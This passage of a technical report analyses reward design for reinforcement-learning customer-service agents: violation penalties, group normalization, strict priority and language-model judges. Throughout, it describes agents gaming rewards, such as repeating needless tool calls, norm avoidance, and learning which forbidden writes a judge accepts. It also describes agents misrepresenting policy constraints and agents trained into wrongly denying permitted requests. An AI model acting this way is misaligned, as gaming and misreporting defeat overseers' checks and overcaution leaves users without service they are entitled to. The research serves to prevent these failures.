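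Agents may make needless tool calls if the reward doesn't penalize them, even when repeats earn nothing. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with tools. One version of the reward measured only the share of reference calls the agent made. The trained agent made 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions. About half were repeats, and in 97 percent of episodes the agent reached its call limit without answering. When the reward also penalized unnecessary calls, the agent made about three calls per question and always answered.

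Giving the bonus only for lookups and confirmations that come before a write removes the gain from repeating them. However, the agent can now earn more by making more writes. It could split one change into two, or make a forbidden change after reading the record and getting the customer's confirmation. In the table, a forbidden cancellation made after both steps earns 0.2, more than one made without either. If every rollout of a task ends in the forbidden cancellation, training reinforces the rollouts that include both steps. A trainer can prevent this by giving the bonus only for writes in the answer key, but that requires a complete key.

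Penalizing a missing step ensures that extra lookups and questions cannot raise the reward above 1. SENTINEL uses such a penalty when an agent changes data without authenticating the customer. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) similarly restricts its rewards for individual tool calls to −1 or 0, because an agent could otherwise gain reward by rerunning a test command to look as if it were repeatedly attempting a fix. A penalty also provides a signal when all rollouts in a group receive the same final-state reward. If four rollouts all cancel correctly but one skips the confirmation, that rollout receives an advantage of −1.73 and the others receive +0.58.

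The penalty makes inaction more attractive, so trainers need to pair it with enough credit for completed requests. It also has no effect on denials, as the table shows, so those still need a required fact from the record or a matched task where the request is allowed.

If the checker sometimes fails to recognize a yes, an agent may also ask for confirmation twice, because the second question lowers the risk of a penalty and doesn't reduce the reward. Some agents repeat the question even without this incentive. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes agents that ask again after the customer has approved a change, and adds an instruction at that point to make the change. A trainer can apply a small penalty in the same situation, when the customer has approved a fully described change and the agent asks about it again. The penalty should not apply if the customer's reply also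 changes the request, since the agent then needs a new yes.

The penalty for needless lookups should be similarly narrow. A program can penalize a second identical read if no write or customer action could have changed the record in between. Penalizing every read outside the answer key would catch more waste, but it would also punish an agent for checking a fact that the task's author left out.

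## How much should a violation cost compared with a completed task?

A policy checker can only count forbidden writes and skipped steps, so the trainer has to decide how heavily to penalize each one relative to the reward for completing a request. If the penalty is too small, the agent will risk issuing refunds that break policy. The agent may earn the most reward by making no changes to the database if the penalty is too large.

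### Four ways to combine success and compliance

The most common form is the reward introduced earlier, r = u − λv, where u is 1 for success and v counts violations. *SENTINEL* uses this form when it subtracts 0.5 for a missing authentication step. It also penalizes invalid tool calls, loops of repeated calls and overlong responses.

A trainer can instead count a success only if the rollout contains no violation. Under strict priority, the trainer compares violations first and uses success only to break ties. Finally, a trainer can keep success and violations as separate signals, standardize each within the group of rollouts, and add them with chosen weights.

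The table compares the first three on four kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | u − λv, λ = 0.5 | u − λv, λ = 2 | Success only if no violation | Rank under strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a permitted change after confirmation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes the same change without confirmation | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrongly denies the change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes a forbidden write | −0.5 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

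When λ is below 1, an agent that skips the confirmation still gets a higher reward than one that wrongly denies the request. When λ is above 1, the order reverses and matches strict priority, as long as no rollout contains more than one violation. If success counts only when there is no violation, the last three rows get the same reward, so a forbidden refund is penalized no more than a wrongful denial.

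### How sure the agent should be before it acts

Sometimes the agent can't fully establish whether the policy allows a request. Let p be the probability that it does. Suppose a correct action or a correct denial earns 1, a wrongful denial earns 0, and a forbidden write earns −λ. Then:

average reward for acting = p − (1 − p)λ

average reward for denying = 1 − p

Acting earns more when p exceeds (1 + λ)/(2 + λ).

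| λ | The agent should act only if p is above | Wrongful denials that cost as much as one forbidden write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5/6 | 5 |
| 18 | 19/20 | 19 |

Operators can use the last column to choose λ. An operator that would accept five wrongful denials to prevent one forbidden write should set λ to 4.

The calculation assumes that the agent carries out every permitted change correctly. If it succeeds only a fraction s of the time and otherwise fails harmlessly, the threshold rises to (1 + λ)/(1 + λ + s). GPT 5.4 succeeded on 43.3 percent of permitted airline changes, which gives thresholds of 70, 82 and 92 percent for λ = 0, 1 and 4. A weak agent therefore has a reason to be cautious even without a penalty.

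A penalty also makes lookups more valuable. Suppose 90 percent of customers who ask for a cancellation are entitled to one. With λ = 0, an agent that grants every request without looking earns 0.9 on average, so checking first can add only 0.1. With λ = 4, the same agent earns 0.5, so checking can add 0.5.

The trainer can also penalize wrongful denials. *InvThink* (2025), a paper on training chat models to respond safely, tests a reward that subtracts 0.3 when the model refuses a request that a safety judge considers safe. If the penalty for a wrongful denial is μ, the threshold becomes (1 + λ)/(2 + λ + μ). When λ = 1, setting μ to 0.3 lowers the threshold from 67 to 61 percent. Applying this penalty requires tasks whose author has established that the policy allows the request.

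Errors in the checker limit how large λ can be. If the checker wrongly flags a fraction f of correct changes, a correct change earns 1 − λf on average. With f = 25 percent and λ = 4, that average is 0, the same reward as for a wrongful denial, so the agent gains nothing by making a change even when it is certain the change is correct. The penalty λ therefore has to stay below 1/f. The error rate f matters for each kind of request separately, because a rule that flags every permitted cabin upgrade has an f of 1 for upgrades, however accurate the checker is overall.

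### What group normalization does to λ

These thresholds describe the behavior that earns the highest average reward. GRPO doesn't follow average reward exactly, because it normalizes rewards within each group.

Suppose that two of four rollouts correctly deny a forbidden cancellation and receive a reward of 1, while the other two carry it out and receive −λ, where λ is the penalty for a violation. The mean reward is (1 − λ)/2 and the standard deviation is (1 + λ)/2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any λ ≥ 0, so raising the penalty from 0 to 100 would not change this update.

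In groups with three different rewards, λ does matter, but its effect may not be what the trainer wants. An example is the customer who asks to cancel a business-class reservation, which the policy allows, and an uninsured economy reservation, which it doesn't.

| Conduct | Reward | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels only the business-class reservation | 1 | +1.73 | +1.41 | +0.91 | +0.59 |
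| Cancels neither (each of two) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.39 | +0.57 |
| Cancels both | −λ | −0.58 | −1.41 | −1.69 | −1.73 |

At λ = 4, training reinforces the two rollouts that did nothing for the customer. At λ = 100, it reinforces them almost as strongly as the rollout that handled the request correctly.

If each violating rollout fails and contains one violation, a harmless failure gets a positive advantage whenever λ is larger than the number of successes divided by the number of violations. In a group of eight with one success and four violations, a λ of 0.3 is enough. In a group with violations but no successes, any positive λ is enough. Such groups are most common early in training, when the agent is still bad at the task.

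The agent can recover from this as long as some rollouts succeed. Once the violations are gone, the group contains only successes and harmless failures, so the update discourages the failures again. But if the successes disappear first, every rollout earns 0 and the update doesn't encourage the agent to act.

Penalizing every forbidden call can also reinforce some violations. Suppose one rollout succeeds, one does nothing, one makes a single forbidden write and one makes ten. With λ = 1, the rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −10. The rollout with one forbidden write receives an advantage of +0.34, so training reinforces it, because the rollout with ten lowers the group's average reward so much. Capping the total penalty per rollout prevents this, but once the agent reaches the cap, further violations add no penalty.

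### Normalizing success and violations separately

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) gives a formula for the distortion. When a trainer combines the signals before normalizing, each signal's actual weight is its chosen weight times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the combined reward. A trainer who raises λ from 1 to 4 to penalize violations more heavily therefore mainly reduces the weight on success, which falls from 0.61 to 0.23 in the table above, while the weight on violations rises only from 0.61 to 0.90.

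Their remedy is to standardize each signal first:

advantage = success weight × standardized success − λ × standardized violations

With a success weight of 1, the group of two denials and two forbidden cancellations now gets advantages of ±(1 + λ), so the penalty affects the update again. But training still reinforces inaction whenever λ exceeds 1, because in the group with two reservations, the rollouts that cancel neither still get a positive advantage.

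Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose the same change in *GDPO* for a different reason. When two rollouts are each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, ordinary GRPO produces the same pair of advantages whether the better rollout leads by one point or two. Normalizing each reward separately makes the update twice as strong for a two-point lead. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to make correctly formatted tool calls, and over five runs separate normalization raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. When they instead left out the division by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3 percent and the model never learned the format.

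Separate normalization doesn't solve the problem when one goal is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve math problems within a length limit. The models met the limit within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped at first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. An agent can likewise satisfy most rules about write calls by making none, so a modest reduction in λ may not get it to make those calls again.

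Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one worked better. When answers earned the length reward only if they were also correct, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. A service agent could likewise earn a compliance bonus only in conversations that also end in the correct state. An agent that did nothing on a permitted request would then earn no bonus.

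Girgis and colleagues also adjust λ automatically during training. They set a target violation rate, and λ rises when the agent's rate is above the target and falls when it is below. They tested this on a driving benchmark whose official score is 0 if the car commits any of several serious violations, such as an at-fault collision.

| Training of the driving model | Score on real scenes | Stays on drivable area |
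|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 78.9% |
| Official all-or-nothing score as the reward | 0.612 | 80.0% |
| Learned λ, signals combined before normalizing | 0.743 | 88.7% |
| Learned λ, signals normalized separately | 0.774 | 92.8% |

Training directly on the all-or-nothing score lowered the model's result on that score. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the reward providing no signal once any violation has reduced it to 0. The learned penalty helped considerably, but even the best version missed the 99 percent target for staying within the drivable area. It also made less progress along the route than the starting model.

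In customer service, an agent that never writes would meet any such target, so the trainer would also need to set a minimum completion rate for permitted requests. Girgis and colleagues did something similar with math problems, rewarding short answers and setting correctness as a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7 percent correctly when the signals were normalized separately, compared with 73.1 percent when they were combined before normalization.

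### Penalizing individual actions alongside the outcome

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) applies separate normalization at the level of single actions. The paper concerns agents that make phone calls for people and must follow rules such as calling only during business hours. One channel rewards the outcome as usual. In the other, a program checks each action, subtracting λ if it breaks a rule and adding β if it fulfills an outstanding requirement, such as a lookup that must precede a change. The penalty applies only to the text of the offending action, so a proper lookup earlier in the rollout isn't penalized.

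The experiments used small simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules required the agent to verify preconditions, read records before changing them, and avoid repeating a request immediately after a refusal. Agents trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With both channels, nearly all episodes were free of violations, success remained high, and the agents took about as many actions as before. The result held for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

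The penalty is only partly responsible for this result. The full method also gives credit for compliant actions, starts with a few scripted demonstrations, and gradually removes the second channel once the agent complies. Without the credit and the demonstrations, training did not reliably produce agents that were both compliant and successful.

Li and Shi also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks with real shell commands. They penalized destructive commands, such as deleting a database.

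| | Outcome only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference between the two agents' success rates is within the variation between runs. The experiment shows that a penalty can reduce harmful actions without making an agent passive. But both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so it provides little evidence of how much a penalty would lower the success rate of an agent that usually completes its tasks.

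Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, using only a penalty for each step that produced an error. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because the surest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing. Adding a credit for progress fixed this in one run of three. In a service setting, an agent that Yu trained on preferences between rollouts made no write calls in 60 conversations.

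From these experiments Li and Shi derive four design rules:

1. Penalize specific actions that a program can verify, never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes produces the compliant behavior, and that it can't satisfy the check by other means.

The third rule differs from the dangerous practice of rewarding lookups in general, although the two seem similar. Li and Shi give credit only for actions that fulfill an outstanding requirement, and they phase it out. In an ablation where they kept the credit throughout, agents drifted toward long, overly compliant episodes. A trainer who can't define outstanding requirements precisely is safer using only a penalty in the second channel, as long as the outcome reward stays in place.

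The fourth rule matters for steps that an agent never takes on its own. Li and Shi built a task in which writes silently fail unless the agent first reads an access file and requests permission. The starting model never read the file, even when its prompt stated the rule, so rewards could not reinforce that step, and every method based only on rewards failed. After a single demonstration, the model succeeded on every new task. A penalty has the same limitation if an agent never asks customers for confirmation, since all rollouts that make the change lose the same amount.

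On τ-bench airline tasks, the results were less encouraging. General rules, such as requiring confirmation before a risky tool call, led the agent to stop making risky calls within a few iterations. Rules taken from the airline policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause this, but no version beat the outcome reward on average. With rules against changing basic economy reservations or using a payment method missing from the customer's profile, a 4-billion-parameter agent's training reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 in 20 iterations. With the outcome reward alone, it rose from 0.09 to 0.50.

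Li and Shi explain that the rules determine which changes are valid, but the hard part is working out which valid change the customer wants. The comparison is also somewhat biased against the penalties because it measures only the final-state reward. The agents trained with rules may have followed procedure better without scoring higher.

### One penalty for the whole history

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tests a simpler penalty, which subtracts λ = 1 from the task reward if the rollout contains any violations, no matter how many. Correcting a violation later doesn't remove the penalty, because the check covers the whole history.

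In Shen's tasks, the agent can earn more reward by breaking an instruction. In one, it has to complete computing jobs, either locally or through requests to an external service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software doesn't enforce the limit, and the agent can complete more work by exceeding it. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, with GRPO and tested each version on 24 tasks, twice with the original limit and twice with a higher limit that permits the extra requests.

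| | Untrained | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with the higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The last row shows that when the instructions permitted more requests, the penalized agent used them and did nearly as much work as the agent trained without the penalty, so the penalty didn't just make it overly cautious.

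Shen also derives that if the best rule-breaking run earns more than the best compliant one, the penalty λ must exceed the difference. In customer service, the penalty needed depends on the violation. A forbidden refund already loses the final-state reward, so a penalty mainly affects decisions under uncertainty. A skipped confirmation doesn't lose that reward, but the agent can usually earn the same reward when it asks for confirmation, so even a small penalty makes complying the better choice. The penalty has to be larger where breaking a rule makes success more likely. For example, if an agent completes 90 percent of changes when it skips the confirmation and 80 percent when it asks, λ has to exceed 0.1.

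The penalty worked much less well on an agent that had already learned to break the limit. When Shen continued training such an agent, it broke the limit in 44 of 48 attempts with the task reward alone and in 34 of 48 with the penalty added. Trainers should therefore include the penalty from the start. The habit can form even when most tasks don't reward a violation. In a training mix where only a quarter of the tasks did, the agent trained without the penalty eventually broke the limit for profit in 97.9 percent of attempts at the computing tasks.

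Some of the learned compliance carried over to new kinds of work. On 32 release tasks where the owner changed the approval rules midway, agents trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 57 of 64 attempts, compared with 34 for agents trained without it. When the tasks also involved changing permissions for an outside vendor, the figures were 36 and 29.

These experiments leave out the hardest part of the service agent's problem. Every task has a compliant way to finish, so the agent never has to refuse a request, and it can't earn full reward by doing nothing. No customer presses for an exception, and the environment detects violations from its own records, without interpreting a conversation.

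### Putting compliance strictly first

Under strict priority, no amount of reward can compensate for a violation, so the trainer doesn't have to choose λ. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on an earlier agent by Neufeld that keeps two estimates for each possible action, one of future violations and one of future reward. Neufeld's agent considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

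In Alcaraz's example, a self-driving taxi has a customer waiting nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The agent discards the first two actions and drives on at 50 km/h to a parking spot. A weighted sum would lead to the same choice only if the penalty exceeded 40, and different rewards would require a different penalty.

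In a small grid world, an agent trained this way committed no violations when it followed its learned behavior, and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In another version it earned the maximum, partly by waiting until evening, when a taxi running late with a passenger was exempt from the speed limit. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A service agent that upgrades a ticket to business class to make it cancellable may be doing the same thing. The checker finds no violation, so no value of λ discourages it.

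Strict priority works poorly for an agent that is rarely certain. Acting nearly always risks a forbidden write, while denying a request almost never does, so the agent would act only if p were exactly 1. Alcaraz's variant solves this by keeping every action whose expected violations are within a tolerance δ of the lowest. For the cancellation decision, the agent would act whenever p is at least 1 − δ. A tolerance of 0.05 gives the same 95 percent threshold as λ = 18, so the trainer still has to choose how much risk to accept.

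The method also needs an estimate for every available action, which is feasible in a grid with eight actions but not for a language model that can write any message. Language-model trainers usually approximate strict priority by ranking outcomes. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), which trains a model to plan robot tasks, gives the lowest reward to plans that violate a safety constraint, a higher one to plans that break a precondition, and a still higher one to plans that only miss the goal. But ranking outcomes doesn't give compliance priority when the agent is unsure. If success earns 1, a harmless failure 0 and a violation −1, the reward is the same as with λ = 1, and the agent still gains on average by acting whenever p exceeds 2/3.

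### Grading penalties by harm and reversibility

A single λ penalizes a wrongly added suitcase as much as a wrongly cancelled reservation on a full flight. The threshold calculation suggests setting a separate penalty for each. An operator might consider wrongly adding the suitcase as bad as two wrongful denials and wrongly cancelling the reservation as bad as twenty, which gives λ = 1 and λ = 19. The agent should add the suitcase if it is at least 67 percent certain and cancel the reservation if it is at least 95 percent certain.

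Group normalization can erase the difference in severity between violations. If the agent denies the request in two rollouts and makes the forbidden change in the other two, the advantages are ±1 whether the change involves a suitcase or a cancellation. Standardizing the violation signal separately doesn't help if the signal includes severity, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. The trainer has to apply severity after normalization, for example by giving each class of violation its own signal and weight. Girgis and colleagues' method allows several constraints, so a trainer could also set a lower target rate for forbidden cancellations than for forbidden suitcase changes.

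Reversibility is easier to measure than harm. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites earlier reinforcement learning methods that penalized agents for making states unreachable, and others that learned which actions are reversible from the order of observations. In a mock database, a trainer can check directly whether any sequence of permitted calls restores the record after a write.

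The final-state reward combined with a history penalty already partly grades violations this way. An agent that restores a delivery address it changed without permission earns 1 − λ, while one that makes a forbidden cancellation, which it can't undo, earns −λ. The agent therefore has a reason to undo a mistake, but still loses reward for making it.

The agent also needs a way to know which calls are dangerous. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained models to ask for confirmation before risky calls. Models trained without labels describing each tool's effects learned to associate asking with particular tool names, and they lost much of the habit when given new tools. One of the study's training methods therefore includes the effects in the tool descriptions. A trainer who uses graded penalties can do the same, so that an agent can recognize an irreversible call even if the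 tool never appeared in training.

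## Can a language model judge compliance well enough to set the reward?

A policy checker can't detect an invented cancellation window or an unprompted offer of compensation, but a language-model judge might. A judge can also score conversations that have no gold final state, as is usual outside a benchmark. But training reinforces whatever the judge approves, including responses it approves by mistake.

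Violations of this kind may be common. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Arora, Nigam and colleagues (2026) describe a customer-support training environment built at Uber. They report that agents misrepresented constraints in about 40 percent of the conversations that an outcome-only reward had scored positively, but they don't describe the sample.

### Turning a policy into a rubric

A judge that is only asked whether the agent complied has to work out which clauses apply and how much each one matters. A rubric settles this in advance. Its author writes one yes-or-no item per clause, states what evidence the judge must find, and gives each item a weight. Some items can void the whole reward. For the forbidden cancellation, part of a rubric might look like this:

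| Item | Evidence the judge must quote | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule the agent cited is in the policy | The agent's message and the matching clause | 0.4 |
| The agent described the booking accurately | The agent's message and the tool result | 0.3 |
| The agent offered compensation only if asked | The customer's request | 0.3 |
| The agent did not claim a change it hadn't made | The agent's message and the list of tool calls | The whole reward |

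An agent that stays silent passes all four items, so a trainer should count those items only in conversations that also pass an outcome check.

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds examples of failure to each checklist item and lets one item depend on another, so an agent gets no credit for reporting a fact before a tool has returned it. GPT-5 wrote the checklists from recorded conversations, at about $0.10 per conversation.

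Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, use items that void the reward:

r = c × (share of subgoals completed + share of required questions asked) / 2

Here c is 0 if the judge finds any forbidden behavior and 1 otherwise. In one task, for example, the agent must not transcribe a voice recording before confirming that it lasts 90 seconds or less.

Rubric items that void the entire reward when failed need an accurate judge. If a rubric has ten such items and the judge wrongly fails each one 3 percent of the time, independently, 26 percent of faultless conversations receive no reward.

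### How judges compare with human reviewers

Im ran 2,160 conversations on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and scored each one with the benchmark's own final-state scoring, a judge, the same judge with the policy text, and a simple rule that checks whether the agent made a write exactly when the task called for one. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. It received the messages, the tool calls and the customer's script, but not the gold final state.

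When the judge scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. It agreed with the final-state check only 56.2 percent of the time, and when they disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the check failed, and failed only 17 that the check passed.

The verdicts can be checked against 120 conversations that Im and a colleague labeled by hand without seeing any automatic scores. The judge passed all 11 confirmed forbidden writes in this set, whether or not it had the policy text. One likely reason is that the judge knew what the customer wanted, so politely granting a requested cancellation looked like a success.

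Im had shortened long transcripts for the judge, so he repeated the test on the 120 conversations with full transcripts and stronger models.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
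| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Write-or-no-write rule | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| Final-state scoring | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, was clearly better than the older judges but still passed more than half of the 11 forbidden writes. When given the policy text, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct. Some of those 40 may contain real violations, because the annotators judged compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, while a strict reader of the policy might object to a missing confirmation.

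The simple rule catches all 11 forbidden writes by construction, which makes its perfect record less impressive. It uses gold information about whether a task calls for a write, and forbidden writes are defined as writes in tasks that call for none. GPT-5.6 Sol did not have this information, but when it judged without the policy text, its agreement with people on task handling was not significantly lower than the rule's.

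People also found compliance hard to judge. The two annotators initially agreed on it in 65 percent of conversations, and in 74 percent after settling on a common criterion. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.3 both times. Labeling every conversation compliant would match the final compliance labels 68.8 percent of the time, more often than any of the evaluators did.

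People seem to agree more on specific claims. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed errors that judges had flagged at particular steps of retail and coding tasks, and their agreement was 0.78 on a similar scale. The tasks and annotators were different, but the result favors rubric items about single steps over one verdict on the whole conversation.

In the same data, accuracy depended on which model was the judge and on its reasoning effort. In the retail conversations, 42 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's flags were false at low reasoning effort, compared with 16 percent at high effort. A larger Qwen3 model had the lowest share of false flags, 11 percent, but it caught far fewer real errors than GPT-OSS-120B at high effort (182 versus 314).

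A judge also needs the facts that determine compliance. Im tested gates in which GPT-4.1 mini reviewed each write before it ran, and found no significant reduction in forbidden writes. In one retail conversation, the reviewing model rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, but the software that prepared the model's input had cut off each message at 800 characters.

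### What training with rubric rewards achieved

Rubric rewards can still train more capable agents. Lyu and colleagues generated 15,096 tool-use tasks and had language models simulate the tools and the customers. A judge with 30 billion parameters scored each rollout against the task's rubric. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on these tasks plus about 4,000 math and search questions, then tested it on τ²-bench:

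| Training of Qwen3-8B | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 32.5% | 8.8% |
| Math and search questions only | 22.0% | 38.2% | 26.1% |
| With tool-use tasks that state every detail | 22.0% | 35.3% | 28.9% |
| With tool-use tasks that leave details out | 34.5% | 57.2% | 38.2% |

The full method scored 12 to 19 points higher than training on math and search alone. But when the instructions stated every detail, so that the agent never had to ask the customer anything, the tool-use tasks added almost nothing. The gains therefore depend heavily on task design and can't be credited to the rubric alone.

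Lyu and colleagues also found that their judge's repeated scores for the same tasks became more consistent as training went on, but they report no test of the judge against labeled violations. Consistent scores can still be inaccurate, since Im's judge almost never changed its verdict and still passed every forbidden write.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with checklist rewards, again using simulated tools. Their judge is a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. It answers each checklist question separately, given the pass condition, examples of failure, a snippet from a reference conversation, and the messages so far, including the agent's private reasoning. It must look for the relevant evidence and go through the failure examples before it answers yes or no.

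The control agents learned by imitating example conversations, a method called supervised fine-tuning. In the first pair below, both agents trained on the same set of general conversations. In the second pair, both started from a stronger model and trained on 5,000 synthetic conversations that used the airline and retail tools.

| Training | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
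| General conversations, imitation | 23.5% | 19.5% | 12.1% | 18.4% |
| General conversations, checklist reward | 27.0% | 36.4% | 16.9% | 26.8% |
| Airline and retail conversations, imitation | 30.0% | 44.7% | 23.7% | 32.8% |
| Airline and retail conversations, checklist reward | 33.0% | 54.2% | 37.0% | 41.4% |

The last agent outperformed the judge model, which averaged 32.0 percent on the same benchmark. A judge can therefore provide a useful reward without being good at handling whole conversations, presumably because checking one item is easier.

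The airline gains are the weakest evidence in the table because they amount to six or seven conversations out of 200, which could be due to chance. Denials also matter most in the airline domain. An agent that got every airline denial right would score about 48 percent even if it failed everything else. Every trained agent in both studies scored below that, so all of them must have failed some denials.

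Neither study compared its rubric with a final-state reward on the same tasks, and both measured success on τ²-bench by the benchmark's usual scoring. Their results show that training with a judge's rewards can help an agent complete more tasks, but not whether it can teach the agent to follow rules that only a judge can check.

Zhang and colleagues also tested where to assign the reward. When they rewarded individual steps, the agent improved fastest at first, but training later collapsed. With one total reward per conversation, the agent improved more slowly but training was more stable. They attribute the collapse to random errors by the judge and the simulated tools, which affect training more often when every step has its own reward. They recommend using detailed criteria but combining them into a single score.

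Letting the judge read the agent's private reasoning is also risky. If the judge checks whether the agent considered all four grounds for cancellation, the agent can learn to write that none applies before every denial. It is safer to check in code that the agent opened the reservation.

### What a judge that passes forbidden writes would teach

In Im's sample, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 forbidden writes and failed 1 of 22 correct denials. If it set the reward for the forbidden cancellation and made errors at those rates, most groups would contain only rewards of 1, so training on them would not discourage the cancellations. In a group of eight where the judge fails one denial, that denial would get an advantage of −2.65 and every other rollout, including any forbidden cancellation, would get +0.38. Tasks with permitted changes would still reinforce writes, so the agent would probably drift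 towards granting every request.

A better judge causes a subtler problem. The table gives hypothetical rewards for four rollouts, with their advantages in parentheses.

| Conduct | Judge that wants a happy customer | Judge swayed by explanations | Final-state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies, and the customer accepts | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.00) |
| Denies, and the customer leaves angry | 0 (−1.73) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.00) |
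| Cancels, citing an invented exception | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Cancels without explanation | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.00) |

The judge in the third column discourages obvious violations but reinforces a forbidden cancellation that comes with a convincing explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy may be closest to this case. It passed 6 of 11 forbidden writes and 44 of 55 correct conversations, so at first it would discourage forbidden writes on average. But the agent would learn which kinds of forbidden write the judge accepts, and the share that passes would rise above the 6 in 11 measured before training.

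*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes rewarding an agent's account of what it did as the most serious error a judge can make, because it gives credit to failures. The paper proposes deriving the rubric from conversations with known outcomes instead of writing it by hand.

An overly strict judge can instead push the trained model toward denying requests. When given the policy text, GPT-5.6 Sol marked 73 percent of correct conversations as failures. If a reward subtracted λ for each failure verdict, and the judge rarely objected to denials, any λ above about 1.4 would make a correct change earn less on average than a wrongful denial.

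Using several judges helps with some errors. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone substantially changed the results. Averaging the judges' scores was no better than the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out rollouts on which the judges disagreed did better than any single judge. But this filter can't remove errors that the judges share. Without the policy text, GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 of Im's 11 forbidden writes and GPT-4.1 passed 9, so at least 8 would have got past both.

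### Code for writes, a judge for the rest

In a simulation, the final-state check and the policy checker catch most forbidden writes, so the trainer can reserve the judge for what they miss. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work this way in 120 customer-service tasks from regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Code checks the order of events, the agent's permissions, and whether the submitted details match what the customer confirmed. A judge with a checklist for each task assesses disclosures and promises, and a conversation has to satisfy both the code checks and the judge.

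In one banking task, the customer reports a wrong transaction by phone. If the bank requires written confirmation, under US rules it must tell the customer so and give the address where the confirmation should be sent. Two agents can file identical disputes when only one gives this notice, so the final database is the same for both.

Of 840 conversations by seven models, 582 reached the right result, but only 116 of those followed the required procedure. Of the 466 that did not, the judge alone caught 329, the code alone caught 38, and both caught 99. Code alone would have missed 71 percent of these failures, which is the strongest evidence for including a judge. Code would probably catch a larger share in other tasks, because in these the software prevented the agent from submitting a change before the customer confirmed it.

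*CXBench* used GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge, the same model that was far too strict when Im gave it the whole policy. An expert reviewed 120 conversations and found that the judge had caught 83 of the 93 that broke a requirement and wrongly failed 4 of the 27 that didn't. A specific checklist probably explains part of the improvement. But the tasks differed from Im's, and the researchers had refined the judge on those same 120 conversations, so its accuracy on new ones may be lower.

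For the airline policy, the work could be divided as follows:

| Requirement | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| The agent read the record, and the record permits the change | Policy checker |
| The agent made the right changes and no others | Final-state check |
| The insurance covers the customer's reason | A judge classifies the reason, then code applies the rule |
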